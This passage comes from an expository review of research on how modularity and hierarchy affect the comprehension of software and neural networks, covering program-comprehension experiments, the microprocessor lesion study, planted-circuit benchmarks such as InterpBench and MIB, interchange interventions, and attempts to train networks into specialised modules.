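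One reason for the disagreement is that inheritance has two opposite effects. It saves writing, because programmers need not copy code that a new class can inherit. In one of Daly's three-level programs, the standard solution involved four or five methods, compared with ten in the flat version. But inheritance also scatters the code a reader has to follow. In Daly's small programs, the name of each class showed what it did, and tracing the program's execution took only two moves between levels in the three-level version and five in the five-level version. In Prechelt and colleagues' longer program, which displays stock-exchange data, tracing took 17 moves with three levels and 21 with five. Even with a printed diagram of the hierarchy, the students in that study worked faster when they could copy a large piece of code and edit it in one place.

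The effect of hierarchy also depends on the task. When undergraduates had to add a second display similar to the first, those with the five-level program were quickest, because they could duplicate the class they had just written, rename it and let it inherit from a different class. Some weaker students in that group had dropped out by then, which exaggerates the advantage. In another task, graduate students had to convert two-digit years to four digits. The five-level program needed half as many changes as the others, yet the average score was 80%, against 90% with three levels and 100% with the flat version. These gaps are not quite statistically significant. Some students apparently didn't use a text search and missed places that needed changing in the more complicated hierarchy.

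To find a better predictor than depth, Prechelt and colleagues combined the average times of 16 groups from their own, Daly's and Cartwright's experiments. They counted *m*, the number of methods that someone has to understand to complete the task, including those that other relevant methods call. The best simple formula for the time in minutes was

*t* = 6.9*m* + 28.

It accounts for 84% of the variation between groups, whereas inheritance depth alone accounts for 10%. Using separate rates for less experienced groups (8.9 minutes per method) and more experienced groups (5.9 minutes) raises the figure to 94%.

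But the formula does not explain Daly's main result. In one of the three-level experiments, *m* was three for the flat program and five for the one with inheritance, so the formula predicts that the program with inheritance takes about 14 minutes longer, but Daly's subjects were quicker with it. Much of the formula's success probably comes from separating Daly's easy tasks, with three to seven relevant methods, from the new ones, with 13 to 17. It is still a more plausible explanation of the effort than depth, and the idea carries over to learned models. The effort of answering a question about a model may depend less on how many levels the model has than on how many of its modules an analyst must understand to answer it. As with *m*, nobody knows that number until much of the work is done.

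Experiments on design patterns, which are standard arrangements of classes for common problems, have been just as hard to reproduce. FORRT's *A controlled experiment in maintenance*, a page in an atlas of replications, lists several mixed or failed attempts to replicate a comparison between patterns and simpler solutions. In a Berlin replication, the only significant result was that people extended the simplified version of one program faster than the version with patterns.

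### Understanding software at work

Laboratory tasks last an hour or two and come with a definite question. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Program Comprehension*, instead recorded 78 professional developers at two Chinese companies for two weeks, a total of 3,148 working hours on seven projects. Software logged the developers' activity in every application, and the researchers inferred from mouse and keyboard use whether someone was editing, navigating, trying to understand something or doing something else. Developers spent about 58% of their time on comprehension. Senior developers spent a smaller share, and developers on projects in maintenance spent a larger one.

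Earlier estimates range from 35%, in a study of ten people, to 70%, in a study of 18 that counted only activity inside programming tools. The method used by Xia and colleagues can count pauses as time spent thinking, and their figure predates AI assistants. Their study also does not compare modular projects with others. But it shows that professionals still spend more time understanding ordinary software than writing it, despite the software's aids to readers.

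Koenemann and Robertson (1991), in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, watched experts modify a complex Pascal program. The experts studied only the parts they considered relevant to the task, and worked from hypotheses about the program instead of reading it systematically. Modules suit this strategy because they let a reader skip parts of the program, but the reader may skip something relevant.

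Understanding a whole system also seems to be a different activity from understanding a piece of code. Levy and Feitelson argue this in *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, based on interviews with experienced developers, architects and managers, followed by a survey. Most research on program comprehension uses short snippets, so it provides little evidence about how people combine their knowledge of the parts.

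Systems made of many services show how hard that can be. A service is a small program that runs separately and communicates with others over a network, which gives it a very firm boundary. In a lecture at MIT, *modular & legible software for AI (& human) coders*, computer scientist Daniel Jackson (2026) used the online bank Monzo as an example of "microservice dependency hell", citing more than 1,500 services with 9,300 dependencies between them. He gave no source for the figures.

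By the counting argument in the previous section, 9,300 dependencies is not a large number for 1,500 services. Fewer than 1% of all pairs of services depend on each other, and a strict hierarchy of 1,500 parts in groups of ten would have about 7,500 links. A system of this size must be hard to follow for some other reason, such as links between distant parts or services that don't match any job a person would recognise.

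Jackson describes two mismatches between modules and functions. In conflation, one module has several functions. For example, a typical "User" class holds a password for logging in, an email address for notifications and a picture for the profile page. In fragmentation, one function is spread over several modules. In one web application, the code for marking an article as a favourite is in four modules. Learned models can have both problems. A polysemantic module conflates functions, and if a function is spread over many modules, ablating any one of them may reveal little about it.

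Jackson's remedy is to build software from independent "concepts", each with one purpose, and to put all coordination into separate, explicit rules. In a restaurant app, one concept records reservations and another keeps track of free tables, and neither refers to the other. Under a separate rule, when someone requests a reservation, the app must find a free table, record the reservation and mark the table as taken. When Jackson's group had a language model write an application in this style, it produced the concepts in one attempt but needed several for the rules. Jackson attributes this to the concepts being familiar from other software, while the rules are specific to the application. If so, much of the difficulty still lies in combining the parts, even in a design meant to be modular.

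### Code that AI systems write

AI assistants let people get working code without writing or even reading it. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao and Haque (2025) had participants work on an existing code base with and without GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. Copilot clearly improved their task performance but did not significantly improve their overall comprehension (*p* = 0.59). Participants whose performance improved more did not understand the code significantly better. Those who did understand it better had gone back more often to inspect and revise it. Qiao and Haque conclude that completing a task is not a reliable sign of understanding, which is consistent with the results for Tempero's students.

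The Copilot experiment found no significant effect on comprehension (*p* = 0.59), but it was small and could have missed one. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents, which carry out whole programming tasks on their own, improved productivity but worsened understanding. Isolating the effect of authorship requires comparing code that people produced with AI to code they wrote themselves. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) makes this comparison. Its 38 recruits ranged from undergraduates to professional developers, and it also covers how well people think they understand such code.

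AI-written code still has names, functions and often comments, but no person remembers why it is the way it is. People's poor understanding of this code therefore suggests that readable modules are not enough by themselves, and that people also learn from writing or checking them. The same problem could arise in interpretability, now that AI systems can describe the parts of a network. People could read a complete set of these descriptions and, like Qiao and Haque's participants, be able to get a task done without knowing how the system works.

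### What source code supplies and weights lack

Names help a reader work out what a value or function is for. *Program Comprehension* (1995) treats meaningful variable names and comments as hints that connect a program to the problem it solves. These hints can be wrong, and a program's structure may decay until it no longer matches the designers' description. But even a wrong name gives the reader a hypothesis. A network's weights have positions in a table but no names, so they don't give the reader this kind of hint.

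Types restrict what a value can be. If a programming language distinguishes dates from prices, someone reading the code knows that a function for dates won't receive a price. In a neural network, every activation is a number, so dates and prices can pass through the same neurons.

A specification defines what a part should do, so developers can tell when its behaviour is a bug. For a neural network, they specify the training objective and sometimes the desired behaviour, but not what each internal part should compute. They can test the whole model against the objective, but they have no defined correct output for testing a module that formed during training.

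Programming languages also enforce interfaces to some extent. In Parnas's second design, a programmer can prevent other modules from reading the stored characters directly, so anyone who changes the storage format knows that no other module relies on it. A network's connections limit which parts receive an activation, but not what those parts use it for. If the activations that carry "Arabic" also reveal how blurred the photograph is, a recogniser may learn to use that too if it improves the results, whether or not an engineer would count it as part of the interface.

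Finally, programs have authors, who had intentions and can sometimes explain them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025), who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that when an ordinary program does something, it does so because a person programmed it to. He contrasts this with generative AI systems, which are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from his co-founder Chris Olah. The contrast is slightly overstated, because a large program can do things that none of its programmers intended, although they can usually trace the behaviour to lines that someone wrote for other reasons.

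### Compiled programs as a closer comparison

A program called a compiler often translates source code into elementary machine instructions before a computer runs it. Developers can then strip out any remaining names of variables and functions. Security researchers routinely have to work out what such a file does, for example when they examine malicious software. In 2022 Olah compared interpreting neural networks to this kind of reverse engineering. In his comparison, the weights correspond to the compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the contents of memory, and features to variables.

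The comparison is fairer than one with source code because it removes most of the aids that weights lack:

| | Source code | Compiled program without names | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Programmers choose them | Mostly gone, though calls to system functions may keep theirs | None for learned parts |
| Types | The programmer declares them or the language tracks them | Analysts infer them from the instructions | All values are numbers |
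| Interfaces | The language enforces some rules | Standard conventions for calling functions remain | Only the size and route of the data |
| Specification of parts | Often exists, may be out of date | Sometimes exists elsewhere | None for learned parts |
| Authors | Can explain their intentions | Exist, but may be out of reach | Wrote the training code, not the weights |

Even so, compiled code keeps much more of its original structure than the table suggests. Suppose a program admits visitors who are 18 or older. The source code compares a variable called "age" with 18. In the compiled version, the name is gone, but the code still compares some value with 18 and then jumps to one of two places. An analyst can guess the rest from where the value came from and what happens next. In a network that learned the rule from examples, hundreds of weights may each contribute a little to the result,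 with no weight of 18 and no single point of decision. The network may also wrongly admit some 17-year-olds.

Instructions also have documented meanings, and a memory location normally holds one value at a time. Compilers reuse locations for different variables, which looks a bit like polysemanticity, but the variables occupy a location one after another. An analyst can tell which one is there by following the order of the instructions. Features in superposition share neurons at the same time. Someone analysing a network therefore has to work out what the "variables" are much earlier, and this is much harder.

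A compiled program normally comes from source code that somebody could read. The analyst may not recover the original text, and by Parnas's argument may be unable to recover the original modules, but knows that a readable version existed, whereas nobody knows whether a network has a readable version.

In other respects, a network is easier to analyse than a compiled program. Malware writers often make their code hard to read on purpose, while the architecture of a network is usually simple and regular. Researchers with the weights can record every activation, run the model on as many inputs as they like, and calculate how a tiny change to any weight would affect the output. They can also make such changes and watch the network's performance decline gradually, whereas changing one instruction in a compiled program may make it crash.

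## Tests of analysis methods on systems whose design is already known

Researchers have tested analysis methods on two kinds of system whose structure was already known: a computer chip, and small neural networks built or trained to follow a particular algorithm.

### Brain research methods applied to a processor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of several early home computers. Hobbyists and engineers had already photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections between its roughly 3,500 transistors (electronic switches) and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording therefore had better data about the chip than any neuroscientist has about a brain.

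The chip is also clearly hierarchical. Transistors form logic gates, gates form one-bit adders, and one-bit adders form an adder for whole bytes. This adder is part of the arithmetic unit, which works alongside registers that each hold one byte. A decoder turns each instruction into signals that switch the other modules on and off. Electrical engineering students learn this description, so Jonas and Kording could check whether any method led towards it.

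"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal. Each game ran for ten seconds and only started up, because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play.

**Lesions.** In a lesion study, researchers damage one part of an animal's brain, which is a form of ablation. Jonas and Kording damaged transistors one at a time by holding each permanently on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture. They found that 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, 200 for only two, and 186 for only one. Damaging any one of another 1,565 made no difference.

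By the usual reasoning, each of those 186 transistors is specialised for a single game. If one stops only Donkey Kong and another stops only Space Invaders, the pair forms a double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders. Presumably a game fails when its start-up needs something that the other games don't use, and a different set of games would give a different list. The chip has modules, but none is dedicated to Donkey Kong, and comparing games can't reveal what the modules do.

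A tuning curve shows how active a neuron is for different values of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor had switched on just before the console drew a pixel, and plotted the count against the pixel's brightness. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they show has a direct role in producing it. The tuning probably arises because the chip does different work at different stages of a game, and the picture's brightness also differs between stages. Naming a neuron or an SAE feature after the inputs that activate it can likewise suggest a role it doesn't have.

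The third method groups transistors by their position and connections. Jonas and Kording had already tried it in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), on the part of the chip that contains the three registers X, Y and S. It distinguished three types of transistor: those that retain a stored value, those that mostly invert a signal, and those that connect the registers to a shared set of wires. Jonas and Kording counted this as a success in 2014 because computer architects would recognise the groups, but by 2017 they found it only "superficially impressive".

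Both judgements are reasonable. The method grouped transistors with similar roles, much as one might sort the parts of an engine into bolts, springs and valves. It didn't identify which transistors work together as a unit, the way certain bolts, springs and valves make up a fuel pump. The researchers also made the task easier by picking a region whose structure they already knew.

Other analyses used the average activity of whole regions, such as the registers or the two parts of the decoder. In one of them, Granger causality, A is taken to influence B if the pasts of A and B together predict B's future better than B's past alone. This analysis correctly showed that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that collects results). But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it showed communication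 between two parts of the decoder that work independently. These errors matter for hierarchical models because the analysis got some of the links between modules wrong even though each recording came from a well-defined module.

Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the chip's transistors into six patterns over time. Some closely followed its clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important to the chip, but knowing that they exist does little to explain how it computes.

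Each analysis thus found something true about transistors or regions, but none showed how parts at one level make up a part at the next. Jonas and Kording give several reasons. The games mixed many computations together, and lesions would have been more informative if they had also controlled which instructions the chip was executing. The compression method assumed linear relationships, and they used no method that could look for a hierarchy. Above all, they had no theory to guide the analysis. They write that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them.

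### Replies to the study

The idea behind the study predates the experiment. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, selects those with faulty video output, and discovers that the video card is necessary for video. The story's moral is that neuroscience keeps discovering effects but lacks a standard model of the mechanisms behind them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) draws the same lesson from the 6502, arguing that the study had enough data but no prior theory of which structures perform which roles.

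*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* responds to Jonas and Kording's study with an example in which such a theory was available. The paper works out the effective wiring of the circuit that tracks which way a fruit fly is facing, then uses optimisation to find connection strengths that would let the circuit work as a ring attractor, in which neurons form a ring and the position of the most active ones represents a direction. Engineers could adapt the resulting mechanism for robots. But the circuit has fewer than a hundred neurons and only one function, and the ring attractor was already a well-known idea. The work is a success for the approach Jonas and Kording recommended, but it gives little reason to trust the methods they tested.

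Another reply concerns what counts as success. Running the simulator does not amount to understanding the chip, even though it reproduces the chip perfectly. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a formal definition that requires a compressed account, so storing a simulation of the entire system does not qualify.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, asked whether lesioning works better when researchers damage several parts at once. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a tiny network that plays Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people. They then removed the network's neurons and connections one at a time.

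Removing the neuron labelled 0 made almost no difference, but cutting the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Removing the neuron also removes that connection and ten others, so the larger lesion did less harm than the smaller one. A neuron left in place without its self-connection may disrupt the rest of the network in a way that a missing neuron does not.

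Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed many combinations of neurons. Testing every combination is possible only in very small networks, because *n* neurons have 2ⁿ combinations, so they sampled 1,000 random orders of removal. For each neuron, they averaged the change in score that removing it caused, given the neurons already removed. This average estimates the Shapley value, which economists use to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. The Shapley values of all the neurons add up to the score of the intact network. Neuron 0 now ranked first by this measure.

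Damaging parts one at a time can therefore mislead, as Béna and Goodman warn. Combined lesions correct this error but only rank parts by importance. To learn what neuron 0 does, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine its connections. They found that it inhibits itself and that it and another neuron inhibit each other.

The reply most relevant to interpretability is Lindsay (2022), *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, which argues that artificial networks are better than a processor for testing analysis methods because they resemble brains more closely and researchers can observe and manipulate every part. Ordinary trained networks have a drawback as test cases, because nobody knows which algorithm they use. Researchers therefore began to make networks whose algorithms they knew.

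### Compiling a program into a network

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to operations a transformer can perform. One program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of characters so far that are a certain letter. The compiler sets the weights directly from the program, without training, so researchers know which component performs each step.

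Analysts can therefore check their findings against the known design, but the test is unusually easy. Most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, no features are in superposition, and the computation uses only a small part of the available space. A method could do well just by looking for nonzero values. The Tracr paper says that people will probably never compile a full language model this way.

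Later benchmarks keep the known program but train the network, so that its weights look more natural. The training depends on the interchange intervention, which is also the main test of whether an explanation of a network is correct.

### Interchange interventions step by step

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and an analyst suspects that one part of it stores *a* + *b*. The test has five steps.

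1. The analyst writes the hypothesis down as an algorithm: compute *s* = *a* + *b*, then output *s* + *c*.
2. She chooses a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 7). Without any intervention, the network outputs 6 for the first and 16 for the second.
3. She predicts the result of a swap. In the source input *s* is 9, and in the base input *c* is 3, so the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12.
4. She runs the network on the source input and records the activations of the suspected part. Then she runs it on the base input, but overwrites that part's activations with the recorded ones.
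5. She compares the network's output with the prediction of 12.

If the part stores *b* + *c* instead, its source value is 12, the network adds the base value of *a*, and the output is 13. If the network doesn't use the part at all, the output stays at 6. Ablation would be less informative here, because setting the part to zero would make the answer wrong under either hypothesis about what it stores, showing only that the part matters.

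One pair of inputs is rarely enough. In this example, a part that stores *a* + *c* also gives 13, since 11 + 2 = 13. With (4, 8, 7) as the source, the three hypotheses predict 15, 16 and 13, so this pair distinguishes them. Analysts therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Even a perfect score does not show that the part itself adds *a* and *b*. The part might store them separately and leave a later part to add them, and every swap of the whole part would give the same result. The hypothesis would then correctly summarise what the part contributes, but not how it works inside. That may be enough for an analyst who wants to describe a module and move on to the next level. Finding where the addition happens would require swapping pieces of the part.

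*Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the general theory behind the test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a mapping between the algorithm's variables and parts of the network such that intervening on a variable always has the same effect as intervening on the matching part. For a variable *V* and its matching part *P*, the condition is

algorithm(base, with *V* from source) = network(base, with *P* from source)

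for every choice of base and source. The mapping need not assign whole neurons to a variable. If *s* lies along a direction that runs diagonally across many neurons, the analyst can rotate the coordinates, swap one coordinate and rotate back. In large networks the condition never holds perfectly, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers settle for approximate abstraction, with the share of matching swaps as its measure.

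### Training a network to follow a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) turned the test into a training method. They started from a known algorithm and decided which components of a new transformer should carry out each step. During training they made the same swaps in the algorithm and the transformer, and adjusted the transformer's weights until the outputs agreed. The components that carry out the algorithm, and the connections between them, are the transformer's circuit.

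An older version of this training had a loophole. Suppose a network has three components, and only one of them should compute the algorithm's output, 3*x* + 2. That component can pass every swap test even if the other two also affect the output, because the tests never swap those two. Gupta and colleagues found that this happens in practice. Their stricter version also swaps the components that should have no effect, and penalises any resulting change in the output.

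The result is a set of 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, the algorithm is a Tracr program. For the last, it is a simplified account of how the language model GPT-2 performs the indirect-object task, which is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name, here "Mary". The models' weights are distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks. Circuit-finding methods also behave more as they do on ordinary networks when run on these models than when run on Tracr's.

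When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping in real values, components outside the planted circuit sometimes affected the output. They suggest that the planted circuits may be slightly impure, or that setting activations to zero may be an unreliable test. Each network also performs only one small task and has too few features to test SAEs meaningfully. Gupta and colleagues regard passing the benchmark as a minimum requirement, since a method that fails on these networks is unlikely to give faithful results on large ones.

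### How well methods recover the planted circuit

Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which tests connections one by one with actual interventions, did best. A method that estimates effects from gradients (how the output would respond to tiny changes) did about as well when it combined several estimates, but poorly with a single one. Earlier comparisons used circuits that people had found by hand in ordinary models, without certainty that they were correct, and showed no clear difference between ACDC and a rival called subnetwork probing. On the planted circuits, where the correct answer was known, ACDC did much better than subnetwork probing, and the difference was very unlikely to be chance (*p* ≈ 0.0004).

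In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested more methods on one planted circuit for the indirect-object task and on ordinary language models doing the same task. For the planted circuit, they measured how well each method ranks connections. A score of 1 means that all the circuit's connections rank above all others, and 0.5 is the expected score for a random ranking. For the ordinary models, they could only measure the average difference in behaviour between the whole model and circuits of different sizes, where 0 is best.

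| Method | How it works | Planted circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | Chance | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of connections | Swaps the value on each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | Estimates the effect of every swap from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, on activations | Combines several such estimates | 0.81 | 0.03 |
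| Attribution patching of components | Scores whole components instead of connections | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Information flow routes | Compares what components send and receive, without interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Learned mask | Trains a filter to keep as few connections as possible | 0.74 | 0.03 |

The best method ranks a connection from the circuit above one from outside it about four times out of five. That is useful but far from complete recovery, especially for a small network that does only one task. Random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths between scores probably mean little.

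The most troubling result is in the second row, where exact patching found the circuit that best reproduced GPT-2's behaviour but did worse than chance at finding the planted one. The two columns come from different networks, and Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. They add that exact patching measures each connection separately, so it can misjudge what happens when several change together. The single lesions in the Space Invaders network had the same limitation. Even so, a circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour well isn't necessarily the one the model uses.

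Researchers usually judge a circuit by replacing everything outside it and checking whether the output stays close to the original. They call this closeness "faithfulness", though it is narrower than agreement with the model's actual computation. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took known circuits, including ten planted ones from InterpBench, and swapped some of their components for others while keeping the size constant. They then compared circuits in pairs to see whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also gave the model's own answers more often on new prompts.

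The score usually ranked the better circuit higher. When the replacement values came from other real inputs, it ranked the worse of two altered circuits higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the planted network. The results were much worse when the replacement values were zeros. In one planted network, the score ranked an altered circuit above the planted one in 72% of comparisons, and those altered circuits matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the planted circuit did.

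Geng and colleagues' explanation is that replacing a circuit's surroundings changes the inputs its components receive, so a circuit can score well because it copes with unnatural inputs. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of the 100 persistent errors they selected. Their own standard of quality also has limits, because it measures only the final answers and still involves replacing the circuit's surroundings. But their results and those from InterpBench together make a good case against using zeros as the replacement value.

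A circuit can be located without anyone knowing what its components do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents 84 planted circuits that had already been located, and compared their explanations with annotations for 163 components. The agents observe a component, propose what it does, test the proposal with interventions and revise it. They produced useful explanations of both components and whole tasks with all four language models tested, but no model was best at everything. Unlike in the 6502 study, the agents received the relevant parts in advance and already knew a great deal about what such parts might do.

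Mueller and colleagues also looked for individual variables in ordinary language models, where the correct variables aren't known in advance. They tested the hypothesis that models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so there is a one to carry, but in 30 + 47 there isn't. If the hypothesis is right, swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best method produced the predicted answer in 65% of swaps at the best layer. When the variable was the answer to a multiple-choice question, the figure was close to 100%. The lower figure could mean that the model only partly relies on a carry, that it represents the carry in a form the methods couldn't find, or that it adds in another way.

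The best method overall was distributed alignment search, which searches for the rotation of the activations that makes the swaps have the effects the hypothesis predicts. SAE features, which researchers obtain without any hypothesis, were no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition on the same benchmark, reports substantial gains for methods that replaced the rotation with a more flexible, nonlinear transformation. However, a more flexible transformation can raise the score without giving the analyst a more accurate account of the model.

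### The objection from unrestricted mappings

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any network counts as implementing almost any algorithm for its task if the mapping *φ* may be any reversible function. The analyst uses *φ* to convert the activations *h* into new coordinates, swaps the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable, and converts back with *φ*⁻¹. The proof shows that for some *φ*, every such swap gives the predicted output.

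The adding network shows roughly why. Suppose a layer's activations differ for every input, so that they identify *a*, *b* and *c* exactly. An unrestricted *φ* can look up which input produced the activations, calculate *a* + *b* and write the result in the first coordinate. After the swap, *φ*⁻¹ maps the new combination of coordinates to activations that make the later layers output the right number. The swap succeeds even if the network never computed *a* + *b*, because *φ* computed it instead.

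The proof needs five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, which is true of texts and digital images. No layer may lose information about the input, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network must have enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps, and it must perform the task correctly. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions usually hold, at least approximately, but they mention exceptions.

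Such a mapping could exist and still be impossible to find, so the researchers also trained some mappings. In one task, a small network was given two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. When the mappings were rotations, the variables for the two comparisons were easy to find in the network's early layers and hard to find in the third. This difference disappeared with flexible mappings, so it is not a good reason to conclude that the network had finished using the variables by the third layer.

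The next tests used language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on the indirect-object task. With a flexible mapping, interchange accuracy, the score on the standard causal test, reached 100% in untrained models with random weights, so a perfect score can come entirely from the analyst's mapping. Accuracy was also high in the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

There are several ways to restrict the mapping, and Sutter and colleagues think the choice depends on the case:

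- **Allow only linear mappings**, such as rotations. In the largest model, the score for linear mappings rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, which is what one would hope to see. But this restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, and there is evidence that some are not. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself.
- **Weigh accuracy against complexity.** An analyst can report how complicated the mapping must be to reach a given score. In the experiments, simpler mappings were enough later in training. Nobody has found a principled exchange rate between the two, and researchers who used probes had the same argument for years without settling it.
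- **Test on new kinds of input.** When the test sentences contained names that had not occurred in training, the flexible mapping failed. It had memorised how to handle particular names.

Running the same search on a network with random weights is an easy additional check. If the mapping succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is not evidence of what training produced.

This objection applies somewhat less to built-in modules. If engineers fixed the boundary between two modules before training, the analyst can't choose whatever set of neurons happens to fit, and any variable that one module sends to the other must be encoded in the activations that cross the boundary. The analyst can still choose a strange code for those activations, unless the modules communicate through a readable interface, such as words or labelled numbers.

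Interchange interventions are still useful despite the theorem. A failed swap under a simple mapping is evidence against a hypothesis, and success is stronger evidence for it when the mapping is simpler and the inputs are more varied. Sutter and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that several algorithms can fit one network equally well, so an analyst should compare the favoured hypothesis with plausible alternatives.

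### An order of analysis

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes analysis as a cycle of decomposition, description and validation, much as Sharkey and colleagues do. The tests on known systems support dividing validation into three steps: testing each part, identifying what passes between the parts, and predicting the behaviour of the whole. With decomposition and description, that makes five steps, which might have gone as follows for the adder in the 6502.

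1. **Find the parts.** The analyst groups transistors by their wiring and joint activity, and keeps more than one grouping under consideration. Repeated patterns might suggest a block made of several nearly identical pieces.
2. **Describe each part.** "Active during Donkey Kong" is too vague to fail a useful test. "Outputs the sum of the two bytes it receives" is specific enough, but only someone who knows what an adder is would think of it.
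3. **Test each part causally.** While the chip adds 2 and 3, the analyst replaces the block's output with the one it gave for 10 and 20. If the description is right, the chip should now store 30. She repeats this with many pairs of numbers and a mapping simple enough to write down in advance.
4. **Identify the interfaces.** She works out which wires bring the two bytes, which carry the sum away, and which signal from the decoder makes the chip use it. Similar swaps on the wires can show what each one carries, which the averaged activity of the regions could not.
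5. **Predict the whole on new inputs.** From the descriptions of the parts and interfaces alone, she predicts what the chip will do with a program that played no role in the earlier steps. If she is wrong although every part passed its own test, the likely culprits are an interface she misread, a part she missed, or a description that holds only for the inputs she had tried.

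## Experiments that train networks to divide into modules

The networks in InterpBench have parts with known functions because researchers chose the algorithm in advance. People usually train a network because they don't have such an algorithm. Several groups have therefore tried weaker constraints, such as limiting the connections between modules, adding a router or penalising mixed signals. They hope the network will divide its task into parts an analyst can recognise.

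### Two modules and two digits

In Béna and Goodman's experiments, each network has two modules, and each module receives an image of one handwritten digit. The correct answer is one module's digit if both digits are odd or both are even, and the other module's digit otherwise. An engineer would design each module to identify its own digit and send the other module only one bit, indicating whether that digit is odd or even. The experiments tested how few connections there must be between the modules for training to produce this division of labour.

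Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They probed the network by freezing it and training a small classifier to read each digit from each module's activations. If a module is specialised, the classifier can read that module's own digit but not the other. They tested ablation by training one classifier on both modules together, then masking a module and recording how much worse the classifier did on each digit. They tested correlation by keeping one digit the same, varying the other and comparing the module's activations.

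Each module has 25 neurons, barely enough for the task, so there are 625 possible connections between modules in each direction. Specialisation was weak even in networks with a structural modularity *Q* above 0.4, which is considered very modular. All three measures of specialisation rose sharply only as *Q* approached its maximum of 0.5. Béna and Goodman conclude that structural modularity does not generally guarantee specialisation unless it is extreme. Removing connections also made the networks less accurate.

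By the formula given earlier, *Q* is 0.4 with about 69 connections each way and 0.49 with six. Reducing the number from six to one raises *Q* by less than 0.01. Even a few connections can carry more than the one bit that the modules need to exchange, so one module may receive enough information to identify the other's digit. *Q* is almost the same whether or not this happens.

Specialisation also depended on the size of the modules and on their inputs. When both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise both digits by itself. When the two digits were often the same, specialisation disappeared, because knowing one digit made the other much easier to predict. Specialisation was stronger when the modules read letters from two different sets.

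In some networks, each module produced its own answer and the more confident answer became the output. One module then often determined every output while the other supplied context. These networks scored lower on the measures of specialisation because the module that determined the output needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman accept that this is arguably also a division of labour, but not the one their measures were designed to detect. An analyst with a fixed idea of what the modules should do could likewise overlook a different division of labour.

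A module's specialisation can also change as the network processes its input over several time steps. In networks with many connections, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. In another test, the digits appeared at random times. A module whose own digit had not yet appeared started to specialise in the other module's digit, then switched when its own appeared. A label such as "reads the left digit" could therefore be accurate at only some time steps.

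Other work supports the main finding. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of simple linear modules, notes that a modular design guarantees that the modules' outputs combine, but not that the modules specialise. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization in recurrent neural networks* describes networks trained to remember two independent things. Their neurons responded to mixtures of the two unless training also penalised the information that two groups of neurons shared. With the penalty, the groups took on different jobs before their connections separated, so an analyst who looked only at the connections during training would have missed the early specialisation.

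### Routers and known rules

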